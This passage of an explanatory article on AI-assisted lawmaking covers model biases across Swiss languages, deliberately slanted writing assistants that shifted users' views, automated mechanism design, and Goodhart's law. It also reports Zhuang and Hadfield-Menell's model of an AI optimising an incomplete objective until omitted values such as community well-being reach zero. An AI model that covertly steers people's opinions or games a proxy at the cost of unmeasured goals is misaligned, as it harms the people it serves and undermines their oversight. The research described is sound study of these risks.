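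The experiment in *Can AI agents make law?* is closer to legal drafting, although its 40 constitutions were for an imaginary community of AI agents. The drafts shared a core of protections, such as freedom from arbitrary termination and a ban on "digital slavery", but the rest varied widely by model. Z-AI's model devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Gemini gave 20% of theirs to prohibitions and the prevention of harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. The choice of supplier can therefore affect which subjects a law covers, which a left-right score would not show.

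### The same proposal in four languages

Barmettler also gave the models the official summaries in Switzerland's four national languages. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages and how often it voted yes in each.

| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
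| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral refused to answer 42% of the questions in Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak regularly, so its 82% comes from about 28 votes. Llama's result in Italian is harder to dismiss. These shifts also did not match the real differences between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, so there is no good reason to think they reflect local opinion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it refused 98% of the short German questions, though it refused only 13% when given the full official text.

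The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude suggest that this problem is largely solvable. Until every model does as well, a country with several official languages would be wise to have the model draft each rule in at least two of them and compare the drafts. If the Italian draft has a stricter penalty than the German one, officials will see that they were making a choice about the penalty without knowing it.

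### How a draft changes the people who edit it

An AI's draft may influence what an official thinks, even though the official can delete any clause. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to argue for one side.

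People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people without an assistant. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they didn't simply accept whatever it offered. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

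A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 participants and covered policy questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce the effect.

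The researchers deliberately slanted these assistants, and an ordinary model would usually influence writers less. The participants were also writing short texts for a study, whereas a government lawyer has a minister's instructions and colleagues who will object. But a default can influence people most when they have no prior view, and the lawyer may have none on whether an injured pedestrian should have to prove carelessness. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. A drafting team could likewise list its main choices before it opens the chatbot.

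### Many governments and a few models

When many legislatures and companies use the same few models, their rules may become more alike. Suppose 30 towns each write a law on delivery robots, and each has a 20% chance of forgetting to say what a robot must do when the pavement is blocked. If the towns work separately, about six will forget, and they can copy the answer from one of the other 24. If all 30 adopt the same draft from the same model, the average number of flawed laws is still six, but there is a one-in-five chance that every town has the gap and no town has an answer to copy. Real cases would fall between these two, because a model's output varies from run to run and towns edit it.

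Using several suppliers may help less than expected. Röttger and colleagues found the models of 2024 strikingly similar in their biases. In Barmettler's questionnaire, leading models from different developers agreed with one another 92.3% of the time, while Swiss politicians agreed with members of their own party 88.6% of the time. Whether a model came from China or the West made no detectable difference. A government that consults a second model may therefore get the same opinion again. The AI constitutions are more encouraging, since models that share opinions can still differ in what they include in a draft.

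Governments copied one another long before AI, and often for good reasons. *Can AI agents make law?* cites the legal historian Alan Watson's view that law develops mainly through borrowing from other places and periods. Every American state has adopted at least part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings, because companies that trade across state lines want the same rules everywhere. A small town is also likely to get a better law by copying a well-tested one than by writing its own.

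If thirty towns used a language model to draft a liability clause, they could all adopt the same one while each believed it had written its own. A legislature that copies a model law at least knows it is copying, though it may not say so publicly. In 2019, an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 state bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model legislation, much of it written by interest groups. Independent drafting was therefore limited even before AI, but AI could make copying harder to trace. Journalists can find copied bills by searching for identical sentences, but that search would miss the same default if a model worded it differently for each town.

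A supplier can change an AI model that ministries depend on, a problem that a printed model law does not have. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the dates of their tests because companies sometimes replace the software behind a model's name. Such an update could change the defaults that every ministry using the model gets from the same prompt, all on the same day. Ascher leaves open whether tools controlled by powerful private companies should ever have a substantive part in federal policymaking.

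A government could avoid surprise updates by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but in the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded words swayed the open-weight models more easily than the closed ones. That difference may be due more to the particular models than to openness, as the comparison included only three closed models.

### The US order on "woke AI"

A large enough customer can also try to change a model's values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Suppliers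 can show compliance by disclosing material such as the system prompt, without handing over the model itself. New contracts must require suppliers that break the rules to pay for removing their models.

Supporters of the order can point to evidence for it. Many studies have found that language models lean left of centre on questionnaires, and Santurkar and colleagues found that developers' training contributed to this. The order cites an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Voters who elect a conservative government have reason to object if a company in San Francisco fills gaps in that government's regulations with liberal defaults. A progressive government would have the same complaint about a model with a conservative slant, and would benefit just as much from seeing the system prompt.

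Critics think the order introduces its own bias. The order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism but no comparable ideas from the right. A supplier that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to train its model away from one side's ideas. This could affect an agency that writes rules under civil rights law, where unintentional discrimination can be a legal question. If the supplier sells the same model to everyone, the change could also affect a city council in Oregon or a ministry in Denmark.

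Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, goes further and calls the order a "bogus attempt to legitimize and deploy Elon Musk's Grok". That claim about motive is hard to establish from the order, which names no product. The Department of Transportation chose Gemini for its drafting plan after the order came out. Grok did take more conservative positions than the other models in the Swedish study, but differing from five similar models doesn't make it the biased one, because they could all be some distance from Swedish voters, in different directions.

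The disclosure rule is the most useful part of the order for rulemaking, because it can reveal an instruction that a reader of the draft would never see. It reveals much less about the effects of training, which even developers can't fully describe. Even a neutral model would have to put some number in the speed limit. An agency that wants its own values in the rule has to choose that number itself and check that the model used it.

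## How can a computer design a rule to reach a stated goal?

Besides correcting a language model's draft, a town that wants a rule to reflect its own values can state its goal as a formula and have a computer search for the rule that scores best. This works for mechanisms, which are rules that set what people get or pay based on what they do or report, such as auctions, income taxes and permit fees. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each situation, instead of having people apply a few general-purpose ones. Researchers call this automated mechanism design.

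A rule designed this way depends on the formula someone chooses and on how they describe the people it will govern. It does not take its defaults from old statutes, as a language model's draft might.

### What goes into the calculation

Suppose a town has one permit to run delivery robots on its main street, and one company applies. The permit is worth either $2,000 or $5,000 to the company. The company knows which, but the town knows only that the two values are equally likely. This private information is the company's *type*. The company gives the town a *report* of its type, which may be false. Based on the report, the rule sets an *outcome* (whether the company gets the permit) and a *payment*.

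If the town asked what the permit is worth and charged that amount, a company that values it at 5 would answer "2" and save 3. Designers therefore usually require *incentive compatibility*, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. They also tend to require *voluntary participation*, meaning that nobody who reports honestly ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. Finally, the computer needs an *objective*, a number to make as large as possible.

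Many real rules reward bluffing, but Conitzer and Sandholm explain that a designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which honesty is each person's best strategy. If people manipulate a rule, the designer can add an interface that asks each person for the truth and then submits the lie that benefits that person most. The results are the same as before, but nobody has a reason to lie to the interface. Economists call this the revelation principle.

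When several people take part, a designer can require that honesty be each person's best choice whatever the others report, or only when the others are honest too. The stricter requirement protects people from a rival's mistakes but leaves fewer rules to choose from. With a single applicant, the two requirements are the same.

### One permit, two prices

Let x(2) be the probability that a company reporting 2 gets the permit, and p(2) the amount it pays. Define x(5) and p(5) in the same way for a report of 5. The computer has to choose these four numbers within the following limits:

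- A company with a value of 2 does not lose by taking part: 2x(2) − p(2) ≥ 0.
- A company with a value of 5 does not lose by taking part: 5x(5) − p(5) ≥ 0.
- A company with a value of 2 does not gain by reporting 5: 2x(2) − p(2) ≥ 2x(5) − p(5).
- A company with a value of 5 does not gain by reporting 2: 5x(5) − p(5) ≥ 5x(2) − p(2).
- Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

If the town wants revenue, its objective is the average payment, ½p(2) + ½p(5). The objective and the limits involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, and this one is small enough to solve by hand.

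Because a company with a value of 2 must not lose, p(2) can be at most 2x(2). Because a company with a value of 5 must not gain by reporting 2, p(5) can be at most 5x(5) − 5x(2) + p(2), which is at most 5x(5) − 3x(2). So the average revenue can be at most

½ × 2x(2) + ½ × [5x(5) − 3x(2)] = 2.5x(5) − 0.5x(2).

This is largest when x(5) = 1 and x(2) = 0, so the company gets the permit only if it reports 5, and it then pays 5. In effect, the town sets a price of 5, earns 2.5 on average, and leaves the permit unused half the time. If the town also offered the permit to a low-value company, it would collect 2 from that company, but it would have to charge a high-value company 3 less, because a high-value company could otherwise pretend to be a low-value one.

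Now suppose the town wants the permit to create as much total value as possible, whether that value goes to the town or the company. Payments drop out of the objective because the town gains whatever the company pays. The objective becomes ½ × 2x(2) + ½ × 5x(5), which is largest when both probabilities are 1. The company then always gets the permit, and the average total value is 3.5. Incentive compatibility requires the same price for both reports, and voluntary participation requires that price to be 2 or less.

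| Price | Average revenue | Company's average gain | Average total value | Permit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Half the time |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Always |
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Always |

The algorithm and the facts about the company are the same in every row, so any differences between the rules come from the stated goal. When the goal is total value, a price of 0 scores as well as a price of 2, and the software will return one of the tied answers without reporting the tie. A town that cares how much of the value goes to the public has to include that in the formula.

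A computer could design the rule by maximising total value plus some multiple of revenue. The best price is then 2 if the multiple is below 2, and 5 if it is above 2. Two councillors who differ slightly over how much revenue matters could therefore get very different rules.

The best price also depends on how likely the town thinks a high value is. If the chance were below 40%, even a town that wanted only revenue would charge 2, because a certain 2 is worth more than that chance of 5. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the general result for auctions of one object, which goes back to the economist Roger Myerson. The seller lowers each bidder's value to account for the revenue that selling to such a bidder would lose elsewhere. The object then goes to the bidder with the highest adjusted value, or to nobody if every adjusted value is negative. In the permit example,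 the low value of 2 becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the town doesn't sell to a company with that value.

### Lotteries and problems without a solution

When a town can't charge people, a lottery sometimes helps. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with abstract outcomes, but their numbers could describe a street where the town may allow large robots, small robots or none. The delivery company is equally likely to carry parcels or furniture, and only the company knows which.

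| Gain to | Large robots | Small robots | No robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, if it delivers parcels | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Company, if it delivers furniture | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Residents | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ideally, the town would allow large robots for furniture and ban robots for parcels. But a parcel company would then claim to deliver furniture, because it gains 1 from large robots and nothing from a ban. The best incentive-compatible rule without a lottery allows the parcel company small robots, for an average total gain of 5. If a coin toss instead decides between small robots and a ban for the parcel company, the company can expect to gain 1 and the residents 2. The company then has no reason to lie, and the average total gain rises to 5.5.

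Lotteries also make the computer's task easier. With two participants, ten types each and three outcomes, there are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible rules without lotteries. With lotteries, the computer only has to find 300 probabilities that satisfy about 2,000 honesty constraints, which is an easy linear program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, without payments or lotteries, the problem is NP-complete even for two participants, so no known method is fast on every large case.

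However, many real applications could not use a randomised rule, as Conitzer (2026) points out in *Open problem*. An applicant who loses a permit on a coin toss may object, for example. Allowing payments can make the design problem easier. If an outside party can keep the payments, a standard family of mechanisms gives the best result straight away. If the participants' payments must cancel out exactly, Conitzer lists it as an open question whether a computer can always find the best non-randomised rule in a reasonable time.

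Designing a rule for selling several items at once is harder still. *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (2012) shows that maximising revenue is computationally hard even with a single buyer. The paper considers a buyer with a possible type for every subset of the items on sale, so twenty items give more than a million types and about a trillion honesty constraints.

Some combinations of goals are impossible to meet. Suppose the permit holder could sell the permit to another company, each side privately knew its own value, and the ranges of possible values overlapped. A town might want honest reports, voluntary participation, payments that balance, and a permit that always ends up with whoever values it more. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can deliver all four, so the town must give up at least one. A computer can still help by calculating how much the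 town would lose by giving up each one.

### Auctions learned by a neural network

One way to deal with large problems is to train a neural network to approximate the best rule. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) did this in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* with RegretNet, a system that designs auctions of several items. One network takes in all the bids and gives each bidder a probability of winning each item. Another sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of what the bidder says its expected winnings are worth, so an honest bidder never expects to lose by taking part.

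Ensuring that bidders can't gain by lying is harder. The researchers measured how far each auction fell short of this goal by its *regret*, the most that a bidder could gain by lying while everyone else's bids stayed the same. During training, the software repeatedly searches for profitable lies, then adjusts the networks to raise more revenue and make those lies less profitable. The networks were trained on 640,000 computer-generated sets of bidders' values.

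The simplest test had one bidder and two items, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The theoretical maximum average revenue was 0.550. RegretNet's auction earned 0.554, which was possible only because it was not perfectly incentive compatible. With two bidders and two items, a case where the best auction was unknown, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from earlier computer searches. The largest test had five bidders and ten items. With two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about 9 hours, while the linear program took 69 hours even though it rounded every value to one of five levels.

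These results depend on how well the software searches for lies, because any lie it misses isn't counted as regret. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*. In auctions with three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's regret stayed at 0.0016, but that of a later system, RegretFormer, rose from a reported 0.005 to 0.366, about 70 times as much. RegretFormer's original test had started each search from a single random lie, whereas RegretNet's had used 1,000. RegretFormer had also seemed to earn more revenue than RegretNet (6.18 against 5.54), but You, Zhuang and colleagues think it probably did so by letting bidders gain more from lying.

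For some auctions, software can replace the search with a proof. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) used mathematical optimisation to verify that no bidder could gain by lying. The check took between 21 and 100 minutes for the ten auctions timed. A government planning to sell anything valuable through a learned auction would be wise to require such a check.

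### Taxes for a simulated economy

An income tax is a mechanism too, because people respond to it by choosing how much to work. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) had a computer learn tax rates by trial and error in a simulated economy. Over ten tax years, simulated workers (four or ten, depending on the experiment) gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each learns to earn more money for less work. A simulated planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner learns to set rates that raise a measure of social welfare.

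Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable. A worker that faces high taxes before it has learned to earn anything may stop working, which leaves the planner with little useful to learn from. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the costs of work first, then random taxes, and let the planner start learning only after the workers had adapted.

The researchers first tried the system in a simpler economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax, and it learned almost the same rates. In the larger economy it did better than the Saez tax on both of the welfare measures they used:

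| Welfare measure | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 workers | Gain over the Saez tax, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' average utility, with more weight on low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, only the most skilled builder directly paid a higher rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins. But that builder then bought less wood and stone, so the two least skilled workers, who sold these materials, also earned less.

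The simulated workers also learned to game the tax. High earners moved income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The learned tax still outperformed the alternatives, because the planner had trained against workers who did this. This gave the planner one advantage over a human drafter, who may discover a loophole only after the law is in force.

The choice of welfare measure mattered as much here as the choice of objective did for the permit. A simplified version of the US federal tax always scored below the Saez tax on weighted utility, but often above it on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the ranking of taxes depends on this choice and could change if people respond in ways the simulation leaves out. For example, the simulated workers cannot hide income.

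The learned schedule would also be hard to defend in a parliament. In the main four-worker economy, it put the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and above that range. Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot explain such schedules intuitively. A finance minister could say that the rates maximised welfare in the simulation, but a taxpayer earning 100 coins would reasonably want a better explanation.

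### Rules that win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by training a system to win votes. They used a game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of 2 to 10 coins each. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

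Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers used three standard rules for dividing it:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
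| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the rich player gets back less than the 5 coins it put in. It may then contribute less, which leaves less for everyone. A good rule has to be fair enough to win votes without discouraging the largest contributor from contributing.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game in earlier trials. These virtual players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins. Another network then learned a rule that won as many of their votes as possible. Next, new human players tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each. They then voted on which rule to play under again, this time for more money. The researchers used the results to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

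The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4%. The AI's rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. People seem to have liked a rule that made allowances for poorer players and punished free riding.

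New players also preferred the AI's rule to those of human referees, by 62.4% to 37.6%. The researchers had trained these referees, 61 former players, for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The referees tended to reward poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

The virtual players had to behave like people for this to work. When the researchers trained a rule on perfectly self-interested players instead, it paid mostly the poorer players, who had three of the four votes. When real people played under that rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of humans. A majority can still vote for a rule that harms a minority, so Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections to the objective, much as constitutions protect minority rights.

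*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the objective was money instead of votes. Four players received resources from a common pool and decided how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool could run out if they kept too much. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of such research, explains that these games can settle into cooperation or ruinous overuse, and that well-chosen incentives can make cooperation more likely.

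Equal shares encouraged free riding, and the pool often collapsed. Shares in proportion to past returns kept more games going, but some players who returned little got less and less until they dropped out. In the first experiment, with 640 people, the AI's rule left players with about 150% more money in total than the best standard rule, and with much less inequality than the proportional rule. The AI's rule often cut off players who kept too much, but usually let them back in after a few rounds.

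The researchers then studied the AI's rule and wrote a simpler one they could explain. It worked about as well, and players liked it more. This is a promising way to use AI in drafting, because the computer finds an unfamiliar idea and people turn it into a rule that others can read.

### Language models as designers

A language model can write a rule in readable form from the start. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025), the model describes each candidate rule, or mechanism, in a few sentences and writes it as a short Python program. Over many rounds, software scores the programs, keeps the best, and prompts the model for variations on them. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a method meant to produce mechanisms that people can understand.

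The task in the multi-facility paper is to decide where to put several shared facilities when people may lie about their own locations. A simple version has one charging station for delivery robots and three shops, at 0, 2 and 10 on a long street. Each shop wants the station close by. If the town puts the station at the average of the reported positions and every shop tells the truth, it goes at 4. But the shop at 10 can claim to be at 28, which moves the station to 10, the shop's real position.

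If the town uses the middle report instead, the station goes to 2, and the shop at 10 can't bring it any closer by lying. This rule is a single line of code that sorts the reports and picks the middle one. An official can read it, and a critic can easily see that it puts the station far from the shop at 10. A rule made up of a neural network's thousands of numbers would be much harder to argue about.

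*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models both to design taxes and to play the taxpayers. Its economy has 100 workers, each run by the small model Llama-3.1-8B with its own invented biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The researchers matched the workers' skills to US census data. At each step, each worker chooses its weekly working hours, from 0 to 100. Once per tax year, a planner run by the same model receives the workers' incomes, past welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. It can then change the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points.

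The planner reached 90% of the highest possible welfare when tax years lasted 128 steps, but only 62.3% when they lasted 8, because the workers hadn't finished adjusting to one tax before the next arrived. Any system that kept revising a real rule could have the same problem, since officials might judge each version before people had time to respond to it.

The planner's results also depended on its prompt. In one comparison, welfare reached 84.9% of the best possible level when the prompt told the planner both to try new tax rates and to keep what worked, but only 63.0% without the advice to keep what worked. The paper is less clear about how the planner compares with the Saez tax, a human formula. It describes welfare under the planner as higher in one place and similar in another.

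Karten and colleagues' welfare formula divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income, so the utility of someone who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as that of someone who earns $200,000. Many people would support giving the poor more weight, but others would call ten times too much or too little. Nobody could tell from the finished tax schedule that the designers had made this choice. In a variant of the simulation, the workers vote at the end of each year on whether to replace the planner, but those votes also come from the language model.

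### Tests on real people

The redistribution rules have been tested on people more than the other systems described here. In the 2022 experiments, thousands of players recruited online earned up to £8 each for a game of 20 to 30 minutes. They voted on rules they had just played under, which is better evidence of what they wanted than answers to a questionnaire. But the stakes were small, and the result of the vote applied for a few more rounds at most.

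*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports a smaller test with people. Paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played under one of the AI Economist's tax schedules, which was competitive with the Saez tax. RegretNet was tested only on computer-generated bidders, and Karten and colleagues tested their taxes only on simulated workers.

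The researchers don't want governments to adopt these rules yet. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, calls its work a proof of concept and does not endorse basing real policy on what the system learned. Koster and colleagues present Democratic AI as a way to develop ideas, and they reject "AI government", in which software makes policy without human intervention.

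The permit calculation would be much easier to use, because a councillor can check it by hand. But the town would still need to know what the permit might be worth and how likely each value is. It would probably have to ask people in the industry, who would have good reason to understate the permit's value.

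## What goes wrong when a rule is written to improve a measured number?

A town that wants revenue from a permit can measure the revenue directly, but it can't directly measure how safe its pavements are or how well its permit office runs. For those goals it uses proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as reported injuries or the average wait for a decision. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

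The damage depends partly on how hard someone optimizes for the measured number. A computer can compare a million versions of a rule, far more than the five a committee might compare.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide these failures into four forms, which often occur together.

In the regressional form, selecting the best score also selects for good luck. Suppose 50 towns try different rules for delivery robots, and a ministry copies the rule from the town with the fewest injuries in the first year. That rule is probably better than average, but the town probably also had a lucky year, so the ministry should expect worse results than the town's first year. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

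The extremal form appears when a rule pushes a measure beyond the range anyone has observed. If injuries fell each time a town lowered its speed limit for delivery robots, from 12 miles per hour to 10 and then to 6, a program that extended the trend might recommend 1 mile per hour. Each trip would then take six times as long as at 6 miles per hour, so the same number of deliveries would put six times as many robots on the pavement at once. Wheelchair users might have to go into the road to get past them.

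In the causal form, a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Towns with long robot ordinances might have fewer injuries because careful councils both write long ordinances and hire inspectors. A language model can easily make an ordinance longer, but that won't give the town more inspectors. An authority can also change the measure directly, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

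The adversarial form involves other people with their own goals. If only companies with more than 20 robots need insurance, a company with 60 can avoid the requirement by splitting into three companies with 20 each. Manheim and Garrabrant relate this form to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

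### How much of a high score is real

The regressional form has a simple formula. Suppose a computer estimates how many days each draft rule would save applicants, compared with the average draft. Each score is the draft's true value plus some noise, meaning random error. If the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, then

expected true value = score × var(true value) / (var(true value) + var(noise)),

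where "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a draft that seems to save 20 days will save 10 on average. The other half of the apparent gain is luck.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers Goodhart's law as part of a wider theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows the variances can correct for it. The correction can also change which rule scores higher. Suppose one draft scored 12 days in a small trial whose noise had three times the variance of the true values, and another scored 8 days in a larger trial where the two variances were equal. The corrected scores are 3 and 4 days, so the draft with the lower original score is the better choice.

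Searching through more drafts makes the exaggeration larger. If true savings and errors both have a standard deviation of 5 days, the best of ten drafts will score about 11 days on average but actually save about 5.4. The best of 10,000 will score about 27 and save about 13.6. The larger search is still worthwhile, but a minister who announced the score would overstate the saving by nearly 14 days instead of about five.

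This reassuring result depends on the bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. Pushing the measure too far may be merely useless, which they call the weak Goodhart's law, or it may harm the goal, which they call the strong one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are independent of the true value and extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the expected true value of a draft that passes falls back to the average of all drafts as the required score rises without limit.

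A software bug can have much the same effect. Suppose that one time in 10,000 the program misplaces a decimal point and records a draft as saving 1,000 days. In a search of ten drafts, this will almost never matter. In a search of 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft is affected, and a draft with the error will win whatever its merits.

### A better average and the same wait

Errors in a score are often systematic, because the rule can change what an office counts. For example, an office might handle 80 simple applications in 10 days each and 20 complex ones in 90 days each, for a mean of 26 days. It asks for a rule that will lower the mean. Rule A adds staff, who cut the complex cases to 60 days. Rule B makes people with complex cases refile twice and counts each of the three filings as a separate 30-day application.

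| | Current rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filings | 80 at 10 days | 80 at 10 days | 80 at 10 days |
| Complex filings | 20 at 90 days | 20 at 60 days | 60 at 30 days |
| Total days of waiting | 2,600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Filings counted | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Mean wait per filing | 26 days | 20 days | 18.6 days |
| Mean wait per person | 26 days | 20 days | 26 days |

A program that minimises the mean wait per filing picks Rule B, although people with complex cases still wait 90 days and now have more forms to fill in. If each complex case were split into nine filings of 10 days each, the mean would drop to 10 days, but nobody would get an answer sooner. The selection formula can't correct for this, because the error comes from the design of the rule.

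The text of Rule B might look respectable. A language model could call the procedure "staged submission" and explain, perhaps correctly, that it lets applicants fix mistakes early.

If the office counted from a person's first filing to the final decision, Rule B would score 26 and Rule A would do better. But a third rule that refused every complex application after one day would score 8.2. Switching to the median wouldn't help, because the median wait is 10 days under the current rule, Rule A and Rule B, and a program told to reduce it would have no reason to help the complex cases. The office would do better to watch several numbers, including refusals and successful appeals, and to have someone read the rule with complex applications in mind.

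### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete goal does damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a "robot" (their word for any AI agent) an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on its objective.

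If this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included feature, so the process would not have settled.

One of their examples is a content-ranking platform where four features matter: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The software's objective includes only the first two features. The starting values below are invented, and no feature can be negative.

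| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 3 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 3 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Content diversity | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| The software's objective | 6 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Total value | 18 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the software does some good, so someone who checked on it partway through would see both the objective and the total value rising, and might well leave it running.

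Losing the omitted features may do limited harm, because they may matter little or have a tolerable minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the total value is certain to fall below any given level. One condition is that moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is impossible or worse. This holds, for example, when each further gain in a feature adds less value than the last but takes at least as many resources. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough.

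Real rules only partly meet these conditions. Constitutions and discrimination law set minimum protections for some of the things an objective might omit. A council that votes once on a statute also does not optimise indefinitely, and it can repeal the statute. The model fits better when software resets a rule every week to improve the same number.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every omitted feature exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. A law could try this with a clause such as "without making any pavement harder to use". But the drafter would have to know which features to protect, and the objective was incomplete because nobody could list them all.

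The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. People choose the features that matter most to them at the moment, let the robot make a small improvement, and then choose again. This works in the model if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If it can be wasteful, the only safe course in the worst case is to turn it off immediately. This supports giving rules expiry dates and regular reviews, and not letting software revise a rule faster than people can observe its effects.

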